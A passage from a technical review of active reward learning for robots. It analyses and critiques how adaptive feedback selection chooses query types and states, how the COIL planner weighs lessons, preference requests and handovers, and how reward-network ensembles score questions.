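| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces an unacceptable action | Replacement: harmless. All other actions in that state: severe |
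| Annotated correction | Also says how bad the robot's action was | The stated severity for that action |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | Picked: harmless. The other: severe |
| Demonstrated action | Shows a safe action | The robot's planned action: harmless if it matches, severe if not |
| Gaze | Looks at the scene | Actions in line with the average gaze: harmless. Others: severe |

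These rules can turn a correct answer into a wrong label. Suppose a robot has a vase on its left and can safely go forward, right or back. If it asks the teacher to rank forward against right, the teacher has to pick one at random, and the learner records the other as severe. If the teacher demonstrates going forward when the robot had planned to go right, the learner records right as severe. If the teacher corrects left to forward, the learner records right and back as severe along with left. Under Jeon and colleagues' choice model, each answer would imply only that the chosen action is probably at least as good as the alternatives.

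### Finding the states worth asking about

The learner first groups states with similar features into clusters, because side effects usually depend on features such as whether a vase is present. After each round of answers, it measures how wrong its earlier predictions were in each cluster $k$:

$$IG(k) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_k|}\sum_{s \in \Omega_k} D_{KL}\big(\hat p_t(s)\,\|\,\hat q_{t-1}(s)\big)$$

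Here $\Omega_k$ is the set of states it asked about in that cluster. For each state, $\hat p_t$ gives the share of actions in each category according to the answers so far, and $\hat q_{t-1}$ gives the shares the model predicted before it learned from the latest round. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more.

The learner then divides the next round's questions among the clusters in proportion to these scores. With ten states to choose and scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it picks six states from the first cluster, three from the second and one from the third. Every cluster gets at least one state, so the learner may still find a mistake in a part of the room it rarely asks about.

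This test is fair because it uses predictions the model made before it received the new answers. However, the formula can give an infinite divergence, and *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* doesn't describe the adjustment needed to prevent this. In the paper's own example, the model predicts that all four actions in a state are harmless, and the answers then mark one as severe. The shares are (1, 0, 0) for the model and (0.75, 0, 0.25) for the answers, so the divergence is infinite. The program presumably replaces the zeros with a small number. With natural logarithms, replacing them with 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.60, while 0.001 gives 1.17, so the choice of number affects where the learner asks next.

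The shares also don't show which action is harmful. If the answers mark only left as severe and the model predicts that only right is, the shares are identical and the divergence is zero. The learner would have no reason to ask more questions there, even though its model would send the robot into the vase.

### Choosing the query type

Once it has a set of states, the learner uses one query type for all of them. It therefore can't request a correction beside the vase and a quick approval in the corridor in the same round. It picks the type $f$ with the highest value of

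$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

where $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the teacher answers, $C(f)$ is the cost of asking, and $V_f$ is the mismatch that remained between the answers and the model after the learner last trained on an answer of that type. The round number is $t$, and $n_f$ counts how often the teacher has given that type of answer. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

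The second term comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Always playing the machine with the best record so far risks missing a better one, so the gambler adds a bonus to machines with few plays. AFS does the same for query types it has rarely used.

Suppose the learner has reached round 5 and is choosing between approval and annotated correction:

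| | Approval | Annotated correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an answer, $\psi$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cost, $C$ | 1 | 3 |
| Remaining mismatch, $V$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Answers received, $n$ | 3 | 1 |
| First term, $\psi/(VC)$ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Total | 2.73 | 3.27 |

The learner asks for an annotated correction. The model fits the answers much better after annotated corrections, but they cost more and the teacher gives them less often, so the first terms are equal. The bonus then favors annotated corrections because the learner has received only one. The bonus does not depend on cost, so the learner explores a type that costs three units as readily as one that costs one.

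### Why the formula divides by "information gain"

Both versions of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* call $V$ the information gain of a query type and describe AFS as maximising it. Yet $V$ is in the formula's denominator, so a higher value lowers the score. Anand and Saisubramanian's earlier paper explains the mismatch, because it treats a lower $V$ as a sign that the query type helped the agent learn. The formula makes sense if $V$ is the error remaining after training.

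This error does not predict how much the next answer will add. Suppose the model already predicts that every action in an empty corridor is harmless, and the learner asks the teacher to approve ten of them. The teacher approves all ten, the model fits the answers perfectly, and $V$ is zero. Approval now looks like the best possible query type, although the learner gained no information from the answers. Expected information gain would have been near zero for these questions. Choosing states where the model was recently wrong makes this problem less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

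A query type can also have a low $V$ because answers to other types have improved the model. Suppose the learner uses demonstrations in round 2, when its model is poor, and records a mismatch of 0.5. By round 20, all the answers so far have improved the model, and the learner records a mismatch of 0.05 for approval. With equal costs and answer probabilities, the first term for approval is ten times as large as the one for demonstrations, even if the two types are equally useful. The learner updates $V$ only for the type it has just received, so demonstrations keep their old score until the learner uses them again.

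A better measure might be the mismatch before training minus the mismatch after it, which would show how much the model's fit improved. The learner already computes both, one to choose states and the other to choose query types. It would still have to try a query type before judging it, but ten predictable approvals would no longer get a high score.

Because AFS relies on past feedback, it needs no rationality coefficient or probability for every possible answer, and scoring seven types takes almost no computation. It may also move away from careless answers, because contradictory answers are hard for the model to fit, which raises $V$, but it would not detect consistent mistakes.

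The journal version adds a rule that stops the learner when the same mismatch falls below a threshold, even if it has budget left. With this rule, the robot incurred penalties in three simulated tasks comparable to those after a full budget of 400. But a random forest can reproduce the answers it trained on and still be wrong elsewhere. A safer rule would stop the learner only once the model correctly predicted a new round of answers it had not yet trained on.

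### When the teacher declines

AFS subtracts the full cost of a query from its budget even if the teacher doesn't answer. If an annotated correction costs 3 units and the teacher gives one 60% of the time, each answer uses 5 units on average. The ratio $\psi/C$ is therefore the average number of answers per unit of budget, which is sensible to maximise.

Penalizing feedback types that people often decline makes less sense if the teacher can dismiss a request with a tap. If refusing takes no effort, a 60% chance of an answer reduces the expected benefit and the expected cost by the same factor, so $\psi$ cancels out and the refusal rate should not affect which type the learner requests. Real refusals fall somewhere between these cases, because even an ignored request may interrupt the teacher.

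The exploration bonus causes a more serious problem, because it grows when the teacher refuses a request. Suppose the teacher declines the annotated correction in the worked example. The round number rises to 6 but the count of answers stays at 1, so the correction's score rises from 3.27 to 3.34. Approval's score rises only to 2.77, so the learner requests the correction again.

If a teacher never gives some type of answer, the count for that type stays at zero and its bonus becomes very large. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bonus is already 12.7 in round 5. Even with the correct value $\psi = 0$, the learner will probably keep making this request until it has used up its budget. Counting requests instead of answers would fix this, because each refusal would then reduce the bonus.

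Recommender systems face a related problem. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (Dai, Flanigan and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some content produces feedback more often than other content, the learning algorithm can harm users even if its objective matches their welfare. For a robot, the equivalent harm is repeatedly making requests that the person has already turned down.

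AFS also treats the chance of an answer as fixed for each feedback type. Anand and Saisubramanian motivate their work with people who are busy or away, but the feedback a person can give depends on what they are doing at the time. A person chopping vegetables can say yes to a robot but can't guide its arm. The method could let $\psi$ vary with the situation, though *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* points out that accurate estimates would be hard to get.

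### What the simulations found

The 2024 workshop paper tested three kinds of task, and the December 2024 version tested four. In three of the four, a robot crosses a city where walking on grass does damage, reaches a goal in a room with vases, or pushes a box through a hazard zone. The fourth is the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken must cross a road without being hit. Freeway used recorded human play and gaze, while programs simulated the teacher in the other tasks.

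Each method had a budget of up to 400 cost units. The workshop paper set the cost of a query between 5 and 9, so a full budget paid for about 44 to 80 requests, each covering a whole batch of states. This table gives the average number of mild and severe side effects in that paper after spending 400 units:

| Task | Ignores side effects | Ghosal and colleagues' method | AFS | Knows the true penalties |
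|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases, avoidable damage | 3.68 mild, 4.22 severe | 1.44, 0.90 | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.03 |
| Vases, unavoidable damage | 6.78, 4.83 | 0.82, 5.14 | 0.66, 1.33 | 1.97, 1.09 |
| Box pushing | 14.40, 5.11 | 18.61, 0.51 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Freeway (severe only) | 751.8 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

AFS performed almost as well as a robot that knew the penalties from the start. Its lead over Ghosal and colleagues' method is weaker evidence about how to choose query types, because that method's reward function didn't fully represent the difference between mild and severe damage. AFS also did as well as or better than baselines that always chose the type that took the teacher the least effort, always chose the type the teacher was most likely to answer, or used AFS with randomly chosen states.

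Avoiding damage made the robot slower. In the journal version's city task, AFS's average travel cost to reach the goal was 64.8, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored the grass. The robot that knew the true penalties had a cost of 51.4, so some detour was right, but AFS was probably too cautious.

The case for switching between types is weaker than the table suggests. Anand and Saisubramanian also measured how often each learner put an action in the right category:

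| Task | Approval only | Corrections only | Annotated corrections only | AFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases, avoidable damage | 73.9% | 83.0% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Vases, unavoidable damage | 69.1% | 76.6% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Box pushing | 61.6% | 70.5% | 92.3% | 83.7% |

A learner that asked only for annotated corrections was more accurate than AFS in all three tasks. Annotated corrections have one of the lowest costs of the feedback types, 6, so the learner's advantage didn't come from more demanding questions. In box pushing, AFS correctly identified no severe side effects, yet its robot caused none. This is probably because AFS labelled them as mild, and even a penalty of 5 makes wrapping the box worthwhile at a cost of 1.

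Accuracy can mislead in the other direction too. In Freeway, gaze alone reached 98.7% accuracy but identified none of the dangerous states. There were about 300,000 harmless states and 4,000 dangerous ones, so labeling every state harmless would give the same accuracy.

Tests of pairs of query types give some support to choosing the order adaptively, because the better order depended on the task. In box pushing, asking for demonstrated actions and then corrections reduced penalties with a smaller budget than the reverse order. In a task where vase damage was unavoidable, starting with corrections worked better.

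When every feedback type had the same cost and chance of an answer, AFS used annotated corrections mainly in the early rounds, then switched to approval or annotated approval. According to Anand and Saisubramanian, approval stays useful because the learner can ask about any action, whereas a correction concerns only what the robot currently plans to do. The way AFS assigns credit could also explain the later preference for approval, since types used late get low mismatch scores when other answers have already improved the model.

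The hand-set costs make the order in the main experiments hard to interpret. Approval had the highest cost, 9, and demonstrated actions had the lowest, 5. Approval even cost more than annotated approval, in which the teacher gives the same answer plus a note. The learner still chose approval often, but there is little reason to expect it to choose the same mix of feedback if the costs were taken from people.

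The evidence for reweighting the clusters is also incomplete. In the city task, the classifier's input distinguished only three kinds of state: concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle. AFS used three clusters and always sampled each one, while its random baseline drew from the whole map and could miss rare states. A learner that queried every cluster equally often might have done nearly as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

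### Thirty people and a Kinova arm

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* reports a study in which 30 people aged 18 to 72 taught a Kinova arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box without hitting obstacles. The study followed pilots with 12 people in simulation and 10 with the robot. Hitting a fragile obstacle with the toy or a sturdy one with the box was a mild side effect. Hitting a fragile obstacle with the box was severe.

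Participants used approval, corrections, ranking and demonstrated actions. They practised four queries of each type, then rated how likely they would be to answer such a query and how much effort it took. AFS used these ratings as $\psi$ and $C$, so the designers no longer had to invent them. Each person then taught four learners, in an order that varied between participants.

| Learner | Average penalty (standard error) | Workload, 1 to 7 | Perceived competence, 1 to 9 |
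|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 (1.21) | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| AFS with random states | 11.55 (1.57) | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| AFS with demonstrated actions only | 10.50 (0.37) | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.64 | 6.68 |

When the learner asked at random states but could still choose its query type, its average penalty was three times as high as when it also chose the states. This result, from real people teaching a physical robot, is the best evidence for AFS.

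Choosing the feedback type also worked better than using only demonstrated actions, but that baseline was weak. Demonstrated actions had done poorly in simulation, and the learner treats any action that differs from the teacher's as unsafe. A learner that received only corrections would have been a stronger baseline.

AFS's lead over Ghosal and colleagues' method is uncertain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than AFS's standard error and the journal version reports no significance test for the penalties. Their method had a standard error of zero, so it must have produced a penalty of 5, equal to one mild collision, for every participant. AFS's penalties varied much more, which suggests that it did very well for some people and badly for others.

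There is also no good evidence that AFS reduced the work of teaching. Workload differed significantly between only one pair of learners, AFS with random states and Ghosal and colleagues' method. Approval took significantly less work than demonstrated actions (2.11 against 2.62), the reverse of their costs in the workshop paper. Participants rated AFS as significantly more competent than the two restricted versions, but not more competent than Ghosal and colleagues' method.

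Participants were less convinced by the questions AFS asked. On a scale of 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 3.79 for matching their preferred types of feedback and 3.14 for asking about the states they considered important. Both averages are below the midpoint, and neither differed significantly from the other learners' ratings. Participants may have misjudged what the robot needed to know, but teachers who think the questions are pointless may still stop answering them.

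The study also does little to test its assumption that answers are accurate. In simulation, the teacher chose only among safe actions, so it never demonstrated a dangerous one. Real participants could make mistakes, but the journal version doesn't report how often they did. It lists biased feedback as an open problem, and AFS has no way to record that one person's approvals are less trustworthy than another's.

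The answer probabilities are also uncertain, since they came from ratings people gave after a few practice queries. The participants were paid volunteers who had set aside an hour to teach a robot. Someone cooking dinner at home might give the same rating but ignore most of the robot's requests. A learner could set $\psi$ from the rating at first, then update it after each request based on whether the person answered.

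## COIL: planning questions across a whole series of tasks

Adaptive feedback selection and the methods before it choose questions that help with one task. But when a robot handles a series of objects, what it learns about one mug may also help with the next five. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) introduced COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning), which plans for the whole series. The robot knows in advance which objects will arrive and in what order, and it has four options for each one.

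| Option | What the person does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill request | Demonstrates how to handle the object | 50, 100 or 200 |
| Preference request | Says how they want it handled | 20 |
| Handover | Deals with the object | 80 |
| Act | Nothing, because the robot uses a skill it has | 10 |

The robot also gets a penalty of 100 if it fails to handle the object safely, and another 100 if it puts the object where the person doesn't want it.

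In COIL, a preference request asks the person to pick their favourite from all the available options, such as three places to put a plate, rather than to choose between two trajectories. A skill request leads to demonstrations, but the robot uses them to learn how to pick up and move that kind of object, not to infer reward weights. COIL learns only which option the person prefers from a short list, and it treats the matter as settled after one answer. In the gridworld tests, the learner gives the chosen place a probability of 1 and the others 0, so Bayes' rule can't correct a mistaken answer later.

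### When a lesson pays for itself

Suppose an object appears $k$ times and a lesson costs $T$. If the robot learns to handle the object, the total cost is $T + 20 + 10k$: one lesson, one preference request and $k$ runs by the robot. If the person handles it every time, the cost is $80k$. The two are equal when

$$k = \frac{T + 20}{70}$$

| Appearances | Handed over | Learned, $T = 50$ | Learned, $T = 100$ | Learned, $T = 200$ |
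|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 130 | 230 |
| 2 | 160 | 90 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 4 | 320 | 110 | 160 | 260 |

With a lesson cost of 50, learning ties with handing over at the first appearance. With a cost of 100, learning is worthwhile from the second appearance, and with a cost of 200, from the fourth.

A rule that looks only at the current object can't find these thresholds. *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) compared such a rule with COIL's predecessor, Act, Delegate or Learn (ADL). In the paper's block-insertion test, a lesson cost 200, a robot attempt cost 10, and a failure added 100. A failed attempt therefore cost only 110 in total, so a robot that compared immediate costs would never ask for a lesson, even with twenty identical blocks to insert. ADL had a lower total cost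 than this rule and the other baselines, but its advantage shrank as the robot started with more skills.

### Lessons as depots

COIL treats the queue as a facility-location problem, like a delivery company's choice of where to open depots. The company pays a fixed cost to open each depot, plus a cost to serve each customer from the nearest open one. Opening more depots raises the total opening cost but makes deliveries cheaper.

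For COIL, the objects are the customers. A lesson is a depot that can serve every later object of the same kind, so those objects share its opening cost. A handover is a depot that serves one customer. A skill the robot already has is a depot that is already open. No depot can serve an object that has already gone past. The robot looks for the set of depots $F'$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{F'} \; \sum_{i \in F'} f_i + \sum_{j} \min_{i \in F'} c_{ij}$$

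Here $f_i$ is the cost of opening depot $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of using it for object $j$. For a skill, the second cost is 10 for the robot's work plus the expected penalties:

$$c_{ij} = 10 + 100\,(1 - \lambda\rho_{ij}) + 100\,(1 - b_j)$$

where $\lambda$ is the probability that a lesson succeeds, $\rho_{ij}$ is the probability that the skill then works on object $j$, and $b_j$ is the probability that the robot has the person's preference right.

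Finding the best set is NP-hard, so COIL uses an approximation that repeatedly opens the depot with the lowest cost per customer. Suppose a lesson costs 100, the robot knows the person's preferences, and the queue contains three mugs and one book. A mug lesson costs 130 for three mugs, or about 43 each, so COIL opens that depot first. A book lesson would cost 110 for one book, so COIL hands the book over for 80 instead. This procedure is also greedy, but it counts the later objects each lesson will serve when it compares costs.

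In general, this approximation guarantees a plan whose cost is at most on the order of $\log n$ times the best cost for $n$ objects. A tighter bound of three times the best cost requires costs that behave like distances. COIL's costs don't, because a handover has an infinite cost for every object except its own. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* reports that the plans were close to those of an exact solver in practice, and that the time saved grew with the length of the queue.

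### Does a preference request pay?

The planner above works with whatever the robot currently believes about the person's preferences. To decide whether to ask, COIL plans once with its current belief, at cost $J$, and once more for each possible answer $\theta$, at cost $J_\theta$. It makes the request if

$$20 + \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, J_\theta \;\leq\; J$$

Suppose each object has three equally likely places, lessons cost 100 and always succeed, and the robot still has three mugs to deal with. If the robot guesses where to put a mug, it is wrong two times in three, so each run has an expected cost of 77. Learning without asking would cost 330 in total, so the robot plans to hand over all three mugs for 240. If it knew the right place, learning would cost only 130. The request adds 20, and the total of 150 is still less than 240, so COIL asks. For the single book, handing it over is the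 best plan whatever the answer is. Asking would raise the cost from 80 to 100, so COIL doesn't ask.

Each answer would provide the same 1.58 bits about its own object. An information-gain score computed for one object at a time would therefore be the same for both questions, even though the answer about the book wouldn't change what the robot did. Callaghan's pizza learner had a similar problem when it asked about weights that didn't affect the pizza it made.

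The test covers only the next preference request, so it can still miss requests that are useful together. Suppose one lesson costs 200 and covers both red and white mugs, three mugs of each colour are coming, and each colour belongs in one of four places. Handing over all six costs 480. After one request about the red mugs, the best plan is to learn to handle those and hand over the white ones, which brings the total to 490 including the request, so COIL doesn't ask. With both requests, the robot could handle all six for 300.

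### Giving up on a failed lesson

Some lessons fail, for instance because an object is too wide for the robot's gripper. COIL tracks its chance of success with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of $s$ successes and $f$ failures:

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

After each lesson, COIL updates the tally and replans the remaining queue. How soon it stops requesting lessons depends on the starting tally. If it begins with nine successes and one failure, one failed lesson lowers $\lambda$ from 0.90 to 0.82. Each run by the robot then saves an expected 52 compared with a handover, so another lesson at 100 is worthwhile if the object will appear at least twice more. If it begins with one success and one failure, a failed lesson lowers $\lambda$ to 0.33 and each run saves only about 3, so the object would have to appear 30 more times to justify another lesson.

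The formula probably makes COIL stop requesting lessons too soon. It assumes that after a failed lesson, the robot would keep attempting the object and incur the penalty each time, but the robot could hand the object over instead. With $\lambda = 0.33$ and six appearances left, the formula gives a cost of 560 for another lesson and the runs after it, compared with 480 for handing over all six. If the robot hands them over only when the lesson fails, the expected cost falls to 440, so the lesson is worth trying.

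In a gridworld where some objects were impossible to learn, updating the tally significantly reduced costs only when lessons were inexpensive and at least half the kinds of object were unlearnable. When lessons were more expensive, COIL often handed objects over from the start, so it had fewer failures to learn from.

### Gridworld: most of the saving came from not asking

The main gridworld test used 30 random sequences of 15 objects, which belonged to about seven kinds on average. Every object was learnable. COIL faced three competitors:

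- C-ADL is the 2022 planner with an added rule. It asks for a preference whenever it is less than 80% sure of it.
- The confidence rule asks for a preference or a lesson whenever it is less than 80% sure, and doesn't consider handing objects over to save effort.
- The information-gain baseline borrows its principle from INQUIRE, but COIL's designers wrote a new score for it.

The last column of the table is simply 15 handovers at 80 each.

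| Lesson cost | COIL | C-ADL | Information gain | Confidence rule | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 631 | 631 | 631 | 631 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 840 | 893 | 974 | 974 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 1,310 | 1,661 | 1,200 |

At the lowest lesson cost, every method had the same total cost, although COIL handed over 2.4 objects on average and the others handed over none. The totals match because, by the break-even formula, learning and handing over cost the same for an object that appears once.

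At a lesson cost of 100, COIL cost 14% less than the information-gain baseline and 6% less than C-ADL, and both differences were significant. COIL and C-ADL taught the robot almost the same number of skills, 4.13 and 4.17. But C-ADL asked for 6.87 preferences and COIL for 4.13, because C-ADL also asked about objects that it then handed over. Those extra requests cost about 55, which accounts for all of the difference of 53 between the two methods.

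At a lesson cost of 200, COIL was not significantly better than C-ADL and barely better than having no robot. C-ADL taught 2.33 skills on average, compared with COIL's 0.37. If C-ADL had kept its lessons but asked for preferences only about the objects it learned, its cost would have been about 1,109, or 4% below COIL's. Despite the "Cost-Optimal" in its name, then, COIL does not always find the lowest-cost plan.

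### Why the information-gain baseline did badly

According to the appendix of *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, the baseline scores a lesson by adding up the improvement in the robot's chance of success over all the remaining objects, then subtracting the cost multiplied by 0.01. Because it counts all the remaining objects, it isn't short-sighted in the obvious sense. The paper uses 0.01 as the scale factor because it gave the lowest average cost of the six values tried.

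That factor overvalues learning. At a lesson cost of 100, for an object that appears once, a lesson scores $1 - 0.01 \times 110 = -0.1$, assuming it works, and a handover scores $-0.8$. The robot therefore asks for the lesson, although handing the object over would have saved 50 overall, counting the preference request. At a lesson cost of 200, the score favours learning once an object appears twice, although the right threshold is four appearances. The reported counts fit the score's thresholds, since the baseline learned every kind of object at 100 and only the repeated kinds at 200.

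So the gridworld result mostly reflects the exchange rate between information and effort. DemPref also needs such a rate, because it subtracts effort from information gain. A greedy learner would need no planner if it valued each later use of a skill at the 70 it actually saves, because it would then apply the break-even formula correctly. Facility location adds little in this gridworld, because a skill works only on objects of the same type and colour, so the robot can decide about each kind separately. It matters more when lessons overlap, such as when one lesson covers most mugs and a few bowls.

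### The simulated arm

In the next test, a simulated Franka arm had to put away 30 objects of seven kinds. It could never learn to put away one kind, the mugs, because they were too wide for its gripper. The results are averages over ten sequences.

| Lesson cost | COIL | COIL without updating $\lambda$ | C-ADL | Information gain | Hand over everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,519 | 1,630 | 1,705 | 2,403 | 2,400 |
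| 100 | 1,722 | 1,940 | 1,990 | 3,839 | 2,400 |
| 200 | 2,099 | 2,495 | 2,644 | 2,528 | 2,400 |

COIL's cost was 11%, 13% and 17% lower than the best competitor's, excluding COIL's own variant. The paper's introduction gives 12% to 20%, apparently because it divides the saving by COIL's cost instead of the competitor's.

The information-gain baseline is a weak comparison here. At the two lower lesson costs, it requested a new lesson for each of the 30 objects and never reused a skill. At the highest, it left every object to the human but still requested about six preferences, which were unnecessary.

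C-ADL is a better test, and it did worse than COIL mainly because it failed more often. At a lesson cost of 100, its lessons, preference requests, handovers and robot runs add up to 1,192, compared with 1,309 for COIL. Most of the remaining cost must come from penalties, about 800 for C-ADL and 410 for COIL. COIL asked more of the person but avoided enough failures to have a lower total cost. Whether that counts as reducing human effort depends on whether 100 is a realistic cost for a failure.

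The evidence that these differences are reliable is also weaker than the published statistics suggest. The paper reports $F$ statistics of 996, 4,445 and 167, which compare the differences between methods with the variation among runs. With ten runs per method, the published averages and standard deviations imply values of about 10, 44 and 1.5. A value of 1.5 could easily be due to chance, although a test that paired the methods' results on each sequence might find stronger evidence of a difference. The same check on the gridworld figures at a lesson cost of 100 gives roughly the published value.

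### The conveyor belt

The next COIL experiment used a physical Franka arm beside a conveyor belt, with five sequences of 20 objects and a lesson cost of 100. The cost of a handover was lowered to 50, which raised the break-even point for a skill from 1.7 uses to three. One object in each sequence was five times as likely to appear as any other, so it would appear about six times and each other object about once. Usually, therefore, only one lesson was worthwhile.

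| | Lessons | Handovers | Preference requests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL, four runs | 1 | 12.25 | 1.5 | 870 |
| C-ADL, four runs | 2 | 9.75 | 14 | 1,075 |
| COIL, run with a failed lesson | 1 | 19 | 1 | 1,280 |
| C-ADL, run with a failed lesson | 6 | 10 | 16 | 2,320 |

COIL's total cost was 19% lower than C-ADL's in the four ordinary runs, whereas the paper reports 23%. Preference requests again explain the gap between the two methods, since C-ADL made 12.5 more of them, which added 250 to its cost, and the total gap was only 205.

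In the fifth run, the robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. COIL stopped requesting lessons after the first one, while C-ADL kept requesting them. COIL's cost was 45% lower, but this is a single run.

Having the person handle all 20 objects would have had a total cost of 1,000. COIL's cost was 13% lower than that when its lessons worked and 28% higher when one failed, while C-ADL's was above 1,000 in both cases. The test had no information-gain baseline, and a pretrained program gave the demonstrations instead of a live teacher. The test shows that the planner can run on a real robot arm, but it provides no evidence about how much effort the planner saves a person.

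### What this says about greedy selection

COIL makes a good case that a learner should consider the later tasks an answer will help with, and shouldn't ask about tasks it is going to hand over. Its case against greedy information gain itself is weaker. COIL tested only one information-gain learner, which it had adapted to a problem that learner wasn't made for, and a different exchange rate would have removed much of the learner's disadvantage in the gridworld.

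Knowing the queue in advance may matter more than the method of planning. The queue is known in a factory that receives its orders each morning, but usually not in a home, where a robot may meet any number of mugs. In the gridworld, at a lesson cost of 100, learning everything cost 974 and required no knowledge of the future. COIL's planner, given perfect knowledge of the queue, reduced that cost by 134, and a robot that had to guess the queue would save less.

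The human costs are assumptions too, and small changes can reverse a decision. If a lesson costs 100, learning to handle an object that appears twice saves only 20, so if the lesson cost rises to 121, the robot should leave the object to the human. COIL cites Koppol and colleagues for the view that demonstrations cost people more than preference queries, but in that study's Lunar Lander task, demonstrations took less time than comparisons. COIL also assumes that preferences never change and that the designer can predict which objects a skill will work on. Vats and colleagues trained a classifier in simulation to make that prediction for the first planner, while COIL uses simple rules such as "same type of object".

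### Looking several questions ahead

COIL plans far ahead over tasks but only one step ahead over preference requests. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead plans ahead over the questions, using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of a session and concentrates on the promising ones. The method chooses each comparison based on the total reduction in uncertainty expected over the rest of the session. In computational tests, it reduced uncertainty more than the baselines within a limited number of rounds. However, it asks only for comparisons, so it doesn't have to choose between query types.

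It isn't clear how often this extra planning is worthwhile. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes both greedy selection and tree search, and notes that greedy selection often performs well in practice and takes less computation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether planning several steps ahead beats greedy information gain when the learner can ask only a few questions.

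*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (September 2026) shows that a rule called Boundary Lookahead can beat greedy information gain, at least in simulation. Boundary Lookahead needed 413 comparisons to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, while information gain needed 563 and random selection needed 958. As the number of dimensions grew, information gain lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random selection. Boundary Lookahead was particularly good at hard-to-separate pairs, so it may have succeeded more because of which pairs it picked than because it looked further ahead.

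*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) still plans only one step ahead, because exact planning is intractable, but improves the measure used at that step. Its assistant, REVOIR, is built on a language model and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result exceeds the cost of asking, much like COIL's test for preference requests. On household tasks with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%.

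REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the robot after it acts, which COIL's test leaves out. Suppose a robot can already handle an object but doesn't know which of three places it belongs in. Asking first costs 30, including the robot's own work. Guessing has an expected cost of 77 if a wrong place carries COIL's penalty of 100. But if the user can instead respond to a wrong guess by pointing to the right place, at a cost of 20, and the robot then moves the object for another 10, guessing also costs 30 on average. If pointing costs less than 20, the robot should act first and let the user correct it.

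## Choosing question types when the learner is a neural network

Most of the learners described so far adjust a few weights on features chosen by a designer, so they can't represent anything those features leave out. A neural network can learn a reward directly from raw states, such as the positions of a robot's joints and nearby objects, so nobody has to list the features first. But it can't calculate exactly how uncertain it is, so every score that depends on that uncertainty is an estimate.

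### An ensemble in place of a belief

INQUIRE represented its belief with sampled vectors of four or eight weights. The reward networks that Metz and colleagues trained have roughly 300,000 weights each, far too many to cover with samples. A learner could also be very unsure of the weights but completely sure of the reward, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every predicted reward the same.

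The usual substitute is an ensemble, in which the designer trains several networks on the same answers from different random starting weights. The networks should make similar predictions where the answers determine the reward, and may differ elsewhere. The learner treats the networks as equally likely candidates and calculates information gain as before, averaging over networks instead of weight vectors. The table shows the result for a comparison, using three networks.

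| Chance each network gives the first trajectory | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48 bits |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.92 bits |

A comparison scores well only if each network predicts a clear winner and the networks predict different ones.

A small ensemble distorts the choice between query types. With three equally likely candidates, the total uncertainty is only $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so no query can score higher, however much its answer would really reveal. The best possible comparison scores 0.92 bits, so a demonstration always scores less than twice as much as a comparison that splits the ensemble cleanly. If a demonstration takes 20 seconds and a comparison takes 10, a learner that ranks by bits per second will always prefer such a comparison. Comparing query types this way therefore requires many more networks than picking good comparisons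 does.

Agreement among the networks can also be misleading. They are trained on the same answers and usually have the same design, so they can all make the same wrong prediction about a situation the teacher never showed them. The learner would then have no reason to ask about that situation.

### One network for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

Mehta and Losey used an ensemble of three networks for a robot arm in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The method turns demonstrations, corrections, and preferences into comparisons, so all three types of feedback train the same networks.

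For a demonstration, the program generates smooth random variations of the teacher's path and trains each network to give the teacher's path a higher reward, as if the teacher had chosen it over each variation in a comparison. For a correction, it trains the networks to give the corrected motion a higher reward than both the stretch of motion it replaced and random variations of the correction. For a comparison, the chosen trajectory needs a higher reward than only the other trajectory shown, since the teacher may have disliked both. In the language of reward-rational choice, the random variations serve as the choice set. The designer can give one type of feedback more weight by generating more variations for it, but Mehta and Losey weighted all three equally.

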